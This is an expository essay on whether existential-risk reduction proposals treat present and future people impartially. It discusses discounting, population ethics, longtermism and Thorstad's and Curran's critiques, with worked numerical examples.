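# Impartiality in Existential-Risk Proposals: Whose Lives Count, Now and in the Future

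## What it means for a risk-reduction proposal to be impartial

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm across the world, whether or not humanity recovers. Philosophers, scientists and some governments have proposed ways of reducing both, from tracking asteroids to stocking underground shelters, and they usually speak for humanity as a whole. We can therefore ask whether their proposals are impartial, meaning that they give equal weight to equal interests, no matter who has those interests or when they live.

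### What counts as an existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition of existential risk in a 2002 essay. Extinction is the clearest case, but Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) describes others that might be about as bad. A nuclear war or a pandemic could leave a small population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning. An oppressive regime could take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change could permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support. Greaves also points out that humanity will die out eventually, whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction is a catastrophe. She adds that it need not be terrible if our descendants evolve into a different species, or move to another planet and live well there.

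One of the definitions Greaves considers uses expected value, the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Let V be the value of the future, C the event in question, and X the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. Then C is an existential catastrophe when

E[V] − E[V | C] > α (E[V] − E[V | X]),

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90 per cent and thinks 50 reasonable too. (She leans toward a refinement in which C has to bring the loss about, so that merely discovering a catastrophe doesn't count as a second one.) If the expected future is worth 100 and extinction would take it to 0, an event that leaves 30 qualifies at the 50 per cent mark but not at 90. Most of the ethics sits in the letter V. Somebody has to decide whose lives go into it, and at what weight, before the formula can classify anything.

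In 2022, the United States Congress adopted a narrower definition of existential risk. Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*) limits the term to the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global scale. A permanent world dictatorship would therefore be an existential catastrophe under Greaves's definition but not under American law.

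*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, argues that even Bostrom's wider definition sets the bar needlessly high, because it excludes disasters that cause mass suffering without ending or permanently crippling humanity. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, European colonisation of the Americas may have killed over 80 per cent of the Indigenous population and brought down the Aztec, Inca and Zapotec civilisations, yet humanity as a whole carried on. The objection is a good reason not to use "existential" as a ranking of whose disasters matter, though it doesn't show that the category is useless.

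### Three kinds of proposal

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides proposals into prevention, response and resilience. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, for example by deflecting an asteroid. Response keeps it from spreading across the world, as early detection of an epidemic might. Resilience makes it more likely that some people survive a global catastrophe and rebuild, for example in refuges stocked and staffed for that purpose.

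Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors express the probability of extinction as p = c × g × e, where c is the probability that a hazard causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe then goes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Halving any one of the three factors halves p, so they advise planners to ask which factor they can halve most often.

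That is sound advice for minimising p, but p isn't everything that people care about. Take some invented numbers: c is one in ten, g is one in five and e is one in twenty, which makes the chance of extinction one in 1,000 and the chance of a global catastrophe one in 50. A prevention programme that halves c brings extinction down to one in 2,000 and global catastrophe down to one in 100. A refuge programme that halves e also brings extinction down to one in 2,000, and leaves the chance of a global catastrophe exactly where it was. The two programmes tie on extinction. For the great majority of people alive today, who would have no place in a refuge, only one of them does anything. (Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors themselves recommend spending on all three kinds when the budget is large enough, which softens the problem.)

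### Impartiality, equal treatment and equal outcomes

Impartiality need not have anything to do with morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) starts from the philosopher Bernard Gert's definition that a person is impartial toward a group, in a certain respect, if their actions in that respect are not influenced by which members of the group gain or lose. A serial killer who chooses victims for their resemblance to a celebrity is impartial with respect to their religion. So anyone who calls a plan impartial needs to say toward whom and in what respect. For example, a health ministry can distribute vaccines impartially among its own citizens while sending none abroad.

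Moral impartiality requires more. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought it self-evident that one individual's good matters no more than another's from what he called the point of view of the universe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jeremy Bentham's older slogan, "each to count for one, none to count for more than one." Few people live like that, and most think they shouldn't. A parent who saw their own child as one among millions would seem monstrous. People ordinarily expect impartiality mainly from those in particular roles, such as judges, umpires and officials. But somebody who proposes to risk strangers' lives for the sake of humanity has arguably taken on such a role.

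A proposal can be impartial without treating everyone identically. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished equal treatment from treatment as an equal. A court that gave every defendant a year in prison, guilty or innocent, would give them equal treatment but would not treat them as equals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) explains a related distinction from Aristotle between numerical equality, which gives everyone the same amount, and proportional equality, which gives people what they are due in light of the relevant differences between them. Giving ten thousand doses of vaccine each to a country of one million and a country of a hundred million would be numerically equal but not proportional, because the smaller country would get a hundred times as many doses per person.

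Impartiality also does not guarantee equal outcomes, and an equal outcome can be terrible, as extinction would be. In 1793 William Godwin imagined a fire in which a rescuer can save either an archbishop or a chambermaid, and the only way to make their fates equal is to let both burn. Godwin would have saved the archbishop because his books would benefit thousands of readers, and he thought this impartial because it counted the readers too. Anyone who would fill a refuge with surgeons and engineers is reasoning much as Godwin did. The encyclopedia's entry on impartiality reasonably questions whether the chambermaid is really an equal in that calculation. A more modest rule requires anyone who wants to give people unequal shares to justify this to everyone affected, with a reason that does not depend on whose side anyone is on.

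### Four questions to ask of any proposal

Anyone who makes a proposal on everyone's behalf must answer four questions: whose interests count, how much they count, who faces the danger or the burden and when, and who decides. These questions would arise if astronomers found an asteroid that might strike the Earth in a hundred years and a few spacefaring states could deflect it.

The planners in those states might do nothing because the likely impact point is elsewhere and they consider only the deaths expected inside their own borders. They would be mistaken about whose interests count.

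Or they might count everyone but give some people less weight. Pure time discounting gives a benefit less weight simply because it comes later. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, about nineteen deaths on the day of impact count as much as one death today, and the mission looks like poor value for money.

Suppose the planners do launch, but the push is too weak to make the asteroid miss Earth. It hits a different country from the one it was heading for, endangering people who had been safe. A plan can lower the total danger and still shift what remains onto other people. Its burdens can also fall unevenly. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk gives the example of states that depend on emissions to meet basic energy needs: a limit on fossil fuels that richer countries could absorb might leave those states unable to supply their people with power.

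The second country may also not have been consulted. Even if the mission worked perfectly, that would be a failure over who decides, because a few governments would have risked other people's lives without giving them a say. The Cambridge centre treats it as an open question who should take part in talks on global catastrophic risk, whether in intergovernmental bodies, in forums that mix states and companies, or within an industry. It also warns that elites tend to produce strategies that protect themselves.

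### Where impartial people still disagree

People who want to be impartial can still rank proposals differently, partly because they disagree about how to treat people who may never exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people; in the narrowest version, only people who already exist count. On an impersonal view, the lives of people who might come to exist also add to the value of an outcome. Suppose everyone alive became infertile tomorrow, painlessly, and lived out a full life. On the narrowest person-affecting view, the only loss would be to people already alive, such as the chance to raise children, while on an impersonal view the billions of good lives that would never happen would also be a loss.

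Greaves links the view that early extinction would be enormously bad to totalism, the impersonal view that adds up the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives, and finds it less clear what person-affecting views imply. Longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, often relies on impersonal reasoning. Neither impersonal nor person-affecting views should be called partial in Gert's sense, because they disagree about who belongs to the group, and his definition takes the group as given.

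Another disagreement is about when to judge. An ex ante judgement looks at each person's prospects before the outcome is known, and an ex post judgement looks at who ends up with what. If a hundred people enter a fair lottery for the last place in a refuge, each has one chance in a hundred, so the plan is equal ex ante. Ex post, one person has a place and ninety-nine have nothing. (Greaves uses the same pair of terms for something else, namely whether an event counts as a catastrophe because of the value actually lost or the loss one should expect.)

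Aggregation means adding up many people's smaller claims so that together they can outweigh one person's larger claim. Suppose a safety trial would kill one volunteer and spare ten million other people a week of illness each. Someone who aggregates may approve of the trial, while someone who refuses to will object that none of the ten million stands to lose nearly as much as the volunteer.

John Taurek went further in 1977 and refused to add up even equal claims. Suppose a lifeguard can reach either one drowning person or five. Most people would save the five. Taurek objected that this gives the one person no chance, and said the lifeguard would show equal respect by flipping a coin, which gives all six a fifty per cent chance. The coin flip saves three people on average, while the usual policy saves five. If a whole population took the place of the five, most people would find flipping a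 coin absurd, but Taurek's objection on behalf of the one person would still apply.

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Suppose a food-storage scheme can improve the life of either a poor farmer or a rich banker by the same amount. Total well-being would be the same either way, but a prioritarian would help the farmer. For example, if the moral value of a life is the square root of its well-being, five extra units add 1 to the value of a life at 4 (the root goes from 2 to 3), but only about a quarter to the value of a life at 100. This is still impartial, because the extra weight depends on how badly off someone is, not on who they are. If the two swapped fortunes, a prioritarian would help the banker.

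### Why partiality is easy to miss

A plan to prevent extinction may favour some people over others, even though extinction would kill everyone and people with very different values can support preventing it. The EA Forum's page on the ethics of existential risk lists five moral foundations that the philosopher Toby Ord has offered for reducing such risk: the future, the present, the past, the virtues of civilisation and humanity's cosmic significance.

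Anyone who adopts the goal of reducing existential risk must also choose the means. Governments close certain borders, restrict certain research and build shelters in certain places, and the people burdened by these measures may not be the ones who gain most from the added safety.

Catastrophes that stop short of extinction matter just as much. In the invented numbers used earlier, they make up nineteen out of every twenty global catastrophes. Some people live and some die in each of them, and a plan can strongly affect who survives. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors cite a list of the people who would be hardest for a pandemic to reach, made up of those in disaster shelters, submarine crews and isolated peoples. These groups are not a fair sample of humanity, yet a planner who looks only at the probability of extinction could count their survival as success.

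The order in which people are exposed is harder to see, because a summary of total risk doesn't show it. Poor communities with weak health care may face a new disease months before a rich capital does, and a response that begins when people in the capital notice the disease comes too late for those communities. The damage can also last longer there. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk says that over a century of disaster studies has found that injustice and inequality slow recovery. It expects the same after a global catastrophe, which is a reasonable guess but an extrapolation from smaller disasters.

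### What each kind of evidence can show

No single method can answer all four questions. Philosophical argument tests principles, usually by applying them to cases like Taurek's, where their implications are hard to accept. It can't establish how often such cases occur. Mathematical models, economic models and simulations show what follows from a set of assumptions. If a model gives future people little weight, the result will be low spending on them, but this is no evidence that the weight was right. Experiments and surveys show what people choose or say under set conditions. These responses may differ from what people would do in an emergency, and they don't establish what people ought to do. The historical record shows what institutions did when the danger and the sacrifices were real, but it includes no case of human extinction.

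## Arguments for counting future people equally

The planners in the asteroid example gave a death in a hundred years about a nineteenth of the weight of one today. Over longer periods, pure time discounting gives stranger results. At a rate of d a year, a death t years away has a weight of 1/(1 + d)^t. Since 1.01^500 is about 145, at 1 per cent a year one death now counts as much as about 145 deaths 500 years from now. At 3 per cent the figure is about 2.6 million, and at 5 per cent about 39 billion, several times the number of people now alive.

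### The case against pure time discounting

Sidgwick held that the time at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness from the universal point of view, though he allowed that effects on later people are less certain. In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. He had discounted the future himself three years earlier, when he told a discussion society that the eventual death of everything, at compound discount, had a present value of almost nothing to him.

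In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared discounting over time with discounting over space. People usually live near the people they owe the most, such as their families, yet nobody proposes to discount an action's effects by some percentage per yard. Parfit examined six arguments for discounting later effects and thought each relied on a factor that only tends to accompany lateness. Later effects may, for example, be less likely or fall on people who are better off. He wanted planners to state such reasons separately because a single discount rate would obscure them.

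The argument from special relations, perhaps the most natural of the six, is that we may favour nearer generations over remote ones, just as parents may favour their children and governments their citizens. Parfit replied that the weight we give to people less closely related to us should level off above zero, since we owe something even to strangers. He also denied that such a discount applies to grave harms. If a government expects fallout from a nuclear test to kill several people, moving the test to an ocean where the dead will be foreigners doesn't make it more acceptable. By the same reasoning, a state might build shelters for its own citizens first, but it couldn't justify burying dangerous waste on the ground that only remote generations would dig it up.

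One objection to counting all generations equally is that, if investment keeps paying off, it might require people to live in near-poverty so that richer successors can live better still. Parfit thought the remedy was a separate principle about fair shares between generations. A discount rate is a poor substitute because it also applies where nobody has to make an extra sacrifice. For example, if preventing a small catastrophe soon costs the same as preventing a much larger one later, the rate can favour preventing the small one.

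Impartiality is compatible with discounting future money to account for growing wealth. Suppose well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that an extra pound does a tenth as much good for someone ten times as rich. At 2 per cent annual growth, incomes rise tenfold in about 116 years, and a planner can reasonably count a pound paid then as a tenth of a pound paid now. This is a reason to discount money but not lives, because a person's death matters no less if they are rich. If later people turn out poorer, a pound paid to them should count for more than a pound paid now.

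Future lives can also be discounted for the chance that nobody will be alive to save. If humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of dying out each year, the chance that anyone is alive in 500 years is about 61 per cent, so a scheme to save lives at that date loses 39 per cent of its expected value. Pure discounting, which gives lives less weight only because they are later, would remove more than 99 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent a year. The two discounts are easy to confuse because they have nearly the same mathematical form, and policy models often combine them in one rate. But the risk of extinction is a fact about the world that people might change, and discounting for it still counts in full the deaths of any later people who do exist.

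### From Parfit's three outcomes to longtermism

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares three outcomes, each worse than the one before: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. But he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth could remain habitable for perhaps another billion years.

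A war that killed 99% of today's population of about 8 billion would kill 7.92 billion people, and a war that killed everyone would kill 80 million more. If only people now alive count, the step from peace to the first war is 99 times as bad as the step from the first war to the second. But if future people count equally, and the survivors of the first war would rebuild and 100 trillion people would live after them, the second step is more than 12,000 times as bad as the first.

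That reversal depends on how likely the survivors are to rebuild. If they had only one chance in ten, and failure meant losing the whole future, the expected loss from the 99 per cent war would be about nine-tenths of the loss from extinction. The step from peace to that war would then be worse than the step from that war to extinction, even for somebody who counts every future person equally. On these assumptions, Parfit's conclusion holds only if the chance of recovery is above about one half.

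McMahan (1986) applied similar reasoning to the Cold War. The essay examines an argument against nuclear deterrence that holds nuclear war to be a greater evil than Soviet domination where future generations are concerned. It defends the assumption that ensuring those generations exist is of the utmost moral importance. People alive at the time would have borne the burden of accepting domination.

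In a 2013 article, Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10^16 lives of a century each. Cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 10^−8 × 10^16, or 100 million lives. He estimated that there could be at least 10^32 such lives if humanity settled the stars, or 10^52 if they were computer simulations. As *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) recounts, he proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok for anyone pursuing the impartial good: maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

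Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend a more careful thesis. They define the far future as everything after some distant date, such as a hundred years from now. They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and delivers much larger benefits there than in the near future. They judge benefits ex ante. Their benchmark for near-term good is distributing bednets against malaria, which saves a life for around $4,000. In their smallest scenario, humanity stays on Earth for a million years at ten billion lives a century, or 10^14 lives in total. If the price held, $4 billion spent on bednets would save a million people. In that scenario, spending the same money on preventing extinction would do as much good if it lowered the risk by one in 100 million.

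In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley state the moral premise that the importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. This modest premise alone doesn't establish longtermism. Somebody can accept it and still deny that additional lives add value, or that anyone can predictably lower the risk. They can also refuse to be guided by tiny probabilities of enormous gains, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that their assumption about such probabilities may be essential. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney add that the standard arguments support only a minimal form of the view. Those arguments cover a few risks and a few decisions, and fall far short of showing that the far future should determine nearly every choice.

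### The non-identity problem

Suppose a community has to choose between two energy policies. Both are safe for at least two centuries. One is riskier after that, but it gives people a somewhat higher standard of living until then. The community chooses the riskier policy, and two centuries later a catastrophe kills thousands of people. It seems obvious that the community wronged them.

Parfit's non-identity problem arises when a community chooses a risky policy over a safe one and the risky policy causes an accident long afterwards. The choice of policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and a child conceived a month later would be a different child. After two centuries, probably nobody alive would have existed under the safe policy. If the victims' lives were worth living up to the accident, the risky policy was not worse for any of them.

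The non-identity problem removes the most familiar complaint that future people could make about a harmful policy. A complaint is usually as strong as what the person stands to lose, and people who would never have lived without the policy lose nothing by its adoption. The problem doesn't affect the complaints of people already alive. It also doesn't apply to a child maimed by a trap that someone left in a wood ten years earlier, if the child would have been born anyway. It bears mainly on slow dangers such as long-lived waste and climate change, where the policy that creates the hazard also changes who will face it.

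In a later talk, Parfit said that principles that imply no objection to the risky policy have clearly false implications. He defended what he called the No-Difference View, on which killing many future people, or greatly lowering their quality of life, is just as bad when it is worse for no one. He had hoped everybody would accept this view, but acknowledged that not everybody had. Other philosophers argue that the victims had a right not to be killed by their ancestors' waste, and that violating a right is wrong whether or not it leaves someone worse off on the whole. This argument is plausible for people who will exist and suffer, but it does not apply to extinction, which would leave no later people to hold rights.

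Any large programme to reduce existential risk will change who is born, so a planner has no fixed list of future people toward whom to be impartial in Gert's sense. The best a planner can do is give the same weight to whoever turns out to exist.

### Does never existing harm anyone?

On the narrowest person-affecting view, never existing harms nobody, because there is nobody to harm. Jan Narveson's slogan from the 1970s was that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

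Parfit argued that causing someone to exist might be good for that person even if it isn't better for them than never existing. Most people agree that saving a newborn's life benefits the child, so it would be odd to insist that starting the same life a moment earlier could not. Causing someone to exist is a special case, because never existing would not have been worse for them. But the general rule that a benefit must leave someone better off than they would otherwise have been can't settle whether this case is an exception. Parfit thought his argument showed only that it is defensible to believe that causing someone to exist can benefit them, and he didn't claim that people who never exist are harmed by it.

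The philosopher John Broome has pointed out an inconsistency in the neutral view, which holds that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a well-being of 5, or the same child with a well-being of 9. If "neither better nor worse" means "exactly as good", the first option is as good as the second and as good as the third. The second and third must then be equally good, which is false, since the child is better off in the third. Defenders can reply that having no child and having one are not comparable in value, but they then have to explain how to choose between such options when survival is at stake.

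Almost everyone thinks it is wrong to create a child who will live in agony, even though not creating the child would benefit nobody. Anyone who treats the misery of possible people as a reason not to create them must explain why their happiness isn't a reason to create them.

The impersonal view has its own problems. If the value of an outcome is simply the sum of well-being, then a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and rejected it. One response is to cap the value that extra people can add within any period, but not the badness of uncompensated suffering, meaning suffering in lives not worth living. Parfit showed that the value of an outcome then depends again on when people live. If one person in ten billion in an enormous future population has a wretched life and the rest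 flourish, the outcome is very good when those lives are spread over many centuries. If the same lives are all lived in one century, the outcome is very bad, because the cap limits the value of the flourishing lives but not the badness of the wretched ones. Parfit could not believe this, and anyone who rejects pure time discounting has the same reason not to.

When a choice leaves a large enough population unaffected, judging outcomes by average well-being works much like adding up the value of each person's life. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) starts with ten billion people at a well-being of 1. If only these people and any new ones count, raising the original ten billion to 2 gives a higher average than adding any number of new people at 1.5, whereas a total view prefers the new people once there are more than about 6.7 billion. But the average must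 also include everyone the choice doesn't affect, such as past people and possibly animals. If this background population is vast and has an average well-being of 0.5, each new person contributes roughly 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 unit, and adding more than ten billion of them becomes the better option.

People who are neutral about future lives still have a strong reason to reduce extinction risk. Lowering the near-term risk by one in a million saves 8,000 of today's 8 billion people in expectation. At $4,000 per life saved, the price of saving lives with bednets, that justifies spending up to $32 million.

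### How concern can narrow in either direction

With a steady population and a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, everything that happens more than 500 years from now carries less than 0.7 per cent of the total weight. In practice, discounting almost entirely disregards most of the people who may ever live, even though it doesn't explicitly exclude anyone.

A large expected future population can outweigh everyone alive today. If 10^14 people are still to come, the present 8 billion are less than a hundredth of one per cent of the total. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in 10,000 is then worth ten billion expected lives, and a planner who only adds up expected lives would accept 8 billion deaths in exchange, provided they did not endanger the future. Most people would find that monstrous, and some would object to the adding itself. Greaves and MacAskill don't recommend anything like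 it. They compare far-future benefits that can be attained without net harm in the near future, and they deny that near-term benefits are small in absolute terms. These limits have to come from something other than the arithmetic.

A plan can also leave out how well future people will live. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a strong world government that would eliminate a 1 per cent chance of extinction by bioterrorism this century, but whose authoritarian control would make the future 5 per cent worse at all later times. Under Maxipok, we should create this government, even though doing so would lower the expected value of the future from 99 to 95 per cent of its full value.

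### Chichilnisky's axioms and Diamond's result

In the 1990s the economist Graciela Chichilnisky proposed two axioms to guard against neglecting either present or future generations. They apply to rankings of infinite sequences of generations whose well-being stays between an upper and a lower limit. The first rules out a "dictatorship of the present", in which, whenever one sequence ranks above another, there is some date after which no change in well-being could reverse the order. The second rules out a "dictatorship of the future", in which no change to any finite number of early generations could reverse the order.

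A discounted total is a dictatorship of the present, since the discounted remainder after a distant enough date is smaller than any given difference. A ranking by the level at which well-being settles in the long run is a dictatorship of the future, because a million generations of misery leave that level unchanged. Given some technical conditions, Chichilnisky showed that an acceptable ranking must combine a part of each kind. In its simplest form it is

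W = θ(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …) + (1 − θ)u∞,

where u₀, u₁ and so on are the well-being of successive generations, u∞ is the long-run level, and δ and θ lie between 0 and 1. The number θ sets how much the discounted total matters relative to the long run.

The formula prevents the two extremes, but economists have found serious defects in it. It still gives earlier generations more weight than later ones. Generations in the middle do worst. A dark age from the year 500 to the year 100,000 barely affects the discounted total, and if people eventually recover, it doesn't affect the long-run level at all. The axioms also don't determine the value of θ.

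There may also be no best policy. Suppose each generation has a well-being of 1, and any one generation can drop to 0 to raise all later ones to 2. With a discount factor δ of 0.48 per generation, roughly equivalent to 3 per cent a year over 25 years, the discounted loss from the sacrifice slightly exceeds the discounted gain. Postponing the sacrifice shrinks that net loss and still brings the long-run level to 2, so waiting one more generation is always better, but if every generation waits, the long-run level stays at 1.

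Existential risk creates a further difficulty. If there is a constant chance of extinction each year, however small, the probability that anyone is alive approaches zero over time. If an empty world counts as 0, the expected long-run level is 0 whatever anyone does, so the second term drops out and only ordinary discounting remains.

Treating infinitely many generations equally also means giving up another desirable property. In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond proved that no ranking of endless sequences of generations can meet three conditions at once. The first is that it treats any two generations equally, so that swapping their levels of well-being makes no difference. The second is that it counts a sequence as better if some generation gains and none loses. The third is that it is continuous, meaning that tiny changes in well-being never cause a jump in the ranking.

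A simpler example shows the source of the problem, if equal treatment extends to reordering infinitely many generations. If the generations' levels of well-being are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, raising the second generation from 0 to 1 benefits someone and harms nobody, so the new sequence should be better. But both sequences contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so each is a rearrangement of the other, and equal treatment makes them equally good.

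Diamond's result shows that a model with no final date cannot meet all three demands. An undiscounted sum does meet them for any finite number of generations, so the result gives no reason to discount deaths 500 years from now, though it is sometimes taken as a defence of discounting.

### How much future there is to expect

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the case for longtermism while granting equal weight across time and a total view of value. He asks what follows if existential risk is as high as many longtermists believe. If every century of human life has value v and carries an extinction risk r, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. That equals four centuries' worth of value at a risk of 20 per cent per century, and almost a thousand centuries' worth at 0.1 per cent.

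If someone lowers this century's risk, r, by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged, the chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving is worth v/r, which includes the value of this century, v, and the expected value of later ones. The gain is the product of the two, fr × v/r = fv. Removing all of this century's risk would therefore be worth only v, the value of one century, because the survivors would face the same dangers again.

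Reducing risk is worth more if the value of each century grows over time, but high risk still limits the gain. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of one century. The most promising defence of the case for reducing risk is what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. If risk stays at 20 per cent for two centuries and then falls to 0.1 per cent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the high risk lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half of one. Thorstad considers three reasons to expect such a fall (growing wisdom, richer societies spending more on safety, and the settlement of space) and finds them all inconclusive. He leaves aside the argument that artificial intelligence could end the dangerous period.

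*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) corrects several well-known estimates. The 10^−8 reduction in risk that Bostrom considers is a reduction in the total risk over a billion years. Even a 10^−8 chance of humanity surviving that long requires the risk per century to fall to about two in a million, which is far lower than one generation can bring it. Other estimates leave out the risks that would remain. One influential study of a $250 billion biosecurity programme put its cost at between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved, on its most favourable model. Thorstad gets $250 to $1,000 by assuming a total risk of 20 per cent a century and a programme that helps only in this century. He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

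Thorstad's remaining correction is to the assumption, common among longtermists, that humanity will fill the available space. Birth rates are falling in most of the world, and he cites a projection that only 20 to 30 billion more people will be born if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. In that case, people alive today would be between a fifth and a third of all present and future people, and a war or famine that stopped well short of extinction might still prevent 1% to 10% as many future lives as extinction would. Thorstad admits that projections over many centuries are fragile, and fertility could recover, but these projections are still better evidence of future population than the number of people a planet could feed.

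The remaining case is weaker than Bostrom's totals suggest but still strong. If there are ten billion lives a century and a risk of 20 per cent each century, a programme that reduces this century's risk to 19.8 per cent is worth 100 million lives by Thorstad's formula. That is about six times its value to the people alive now. Future people therefore strengthen the argument without making everyone else's interests negligible, even when a planner gives them no less weight for living later.

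Longtermists reply that nobody can be sure the risk will stay high. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that after two dangerous centuries it falls to one in a million per century. In that case, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 16,000 centuries, so the 1 per cent chance alone contributes 160 centuries to the expected value. The weight given to the future then depends mainly on how much confidence to place in a safe era that nobody has good evidence about, and on whether such a speculative possibility should outweigh the needs of people who certainly exist.

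## Arguments from the claims of each individual

The usual case for longtermism relies on adding up small improvements in the prospects of an enormous number of people, and some philosophers object to this adding. They can agree that people born in the year 5000 matter as much as people alive today and still think a donor should usually help somebody who is dying now.

### Contractualism and the late train

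Many arguments from individual claims draw on contractualism, the theory that T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. In other words, people should act only in ways they can justify to each person they affect.

In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, the philosopher Emma Curran describes two limits on how people may object to a principle. They can appeal only to what the principle would do to them, not to its effect on total well-being in the world. They also have to object one at a time, so a hundred people with headaches can't pool them into one large complaint against saving somebody's life. A rescuer has to compare each headache with the death separately.

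*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) uses a train to show the appeal of this rule. An unconscious man is lying on the track ahead of a driverless train. A bystander can save him by pulling a lever that stops the train, but this would make all the passengers somewhat late. It seems clear that she must pull the lever, however many passengers there are. But if one death is as bad as ten million late arrivals, a bystander who simply added up harms would let the train kill him if it carried more than ten million passengers.

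Curran's claim is about what the bystander ought to do, and she leaves aside whether eleven million delays would be a worse outcome than a death. She gives two reasons for not adding up the delays. First, each passenger is late only once, so the total is not a harm to anyone. John Rawls and Robert Nozick made similar points about the separateness of persons. Second, it seems disrespectful to the man to weigh his life against other people's delays.

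Someone who never adds up complaints must help the person with the strongest one, even when thousands of others have complaints nearly as strong. Many philosophers find this too strict. If a doctor can save either one person from death or ten from quadriplegia, it seems reasonable to let the ten cases of quadriplegia count together. Defenders of partial aggregation allow this, but they add up complaints only when they are "relevant", meaning strong enough to compare with the strongest complaint on the other side, so they would count cases of quadriplegia against a death but not cases of someone being late.

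Scanlon also thought that a rescuer should save two people rather than one when all three face the same harm, and he tried to show this without adding their claims together. He argued that if the rescuer treated the choice as a tie, the second person in the pair could complain that the rescuer was ignoring their presence.

### Ten patients or a hundred million people

In Curran's central example, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay to treat ten patients, who will certainly die without treatment and almost certainly survive with it, or fund research into AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk that an AI-related catastrophe will kill them all within their lifetimes, and funding the research would halve that risk.

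The donation reduces the expected number of deaths in the country from 100 to 50. The research therefore saves 50 lives in expectation, compared with ten for the treatment. Anyone who maximises expected lives saved will choose the research.

Ex ante, we compare how each option changes each person's prospects. The treatment raises each patient's chance of survival by almost 100 percentage points, while the research raises each citizen's chance by one in two million. Each patient's complaint is therefore about two million times as strong as any citizen's, so anyone who rejects all aggregation must fund the treatment.

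A partial aggregator could still choose the research if a tiny risk of death were relevant to a near-certain death. Curran tests this with a rule based on the work of Alex Voorhoeve, under which a smaller harm is relevant to a larger one only if a person may refuse to suffer the smaller harm to save someone else from the larger. In her example, a man sees a child choking across a road with poor visibility. If he crosses, he runs a very small risk of being killed by a car. Most people think he must cross anyway. So by this rule, a tiny risk of death isn't relevant to a near-certain death, and the partial aggregator must also fund the treatment.

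That test is less convincing when it is applied to many people at once. If 100 million people each accepted a separate one-in-two-million risk of death to save the same ten patients, each would be doing no more than Harry, but about fifty of them would die.

We can assess people's complaints ex ante, by each person's risk of dying, or ex post, by whether somebody will die, whoever it turns out to be. *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran 2022) illustrates the difference with five doses of a medicine. Bernard is ill and needs all five to survive. Exactly one of five other people will catch the same fatal disease, but nobody knows which, and one dose each would protect them all. Ex ante, Bernard's near-certain death outweighs each of the others' one-in-five risk. Ex post, the complaints are equal because one person dies either way.

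This suggests that Arthur should choose the research, since fifty deaths outnumber ten. Curran disagrees because the research could not save exactly fifty people in any outcome. The donation has a one in two million chance of preventing the catastrophe and saving everyone in the country, and otherwise it saves nobody. Ex post, there are 100 million possible complaints of death, and Curran discounts each one by 99.99995 per cent, the chance that the donation makes no difference. Each complaint is therefore weaker than any one patient's complaint, which is hardly discounted at all.

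Curran thinks a partial aggregator should reach the same verdict. If Arthur let the ten patients die, he couldn't tell them that other people would have died if he had treated them, because he would be almost certain that this was false. Her test for relevance gives the same result, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a one-in-two-million increase in their own risk of death.

Her ex post verdict would change if the citizens' risks were independent, as they might be with a rare disease that doesn't spread. Halving each person's risk would then almost certainly save between 30 and 70 people, and Arthur could tell the ten patients that he was saving about fifty others from the same fate. The ex ante verdict would stay the same, since each citizen's chance of survival would still rise by only one in two million.

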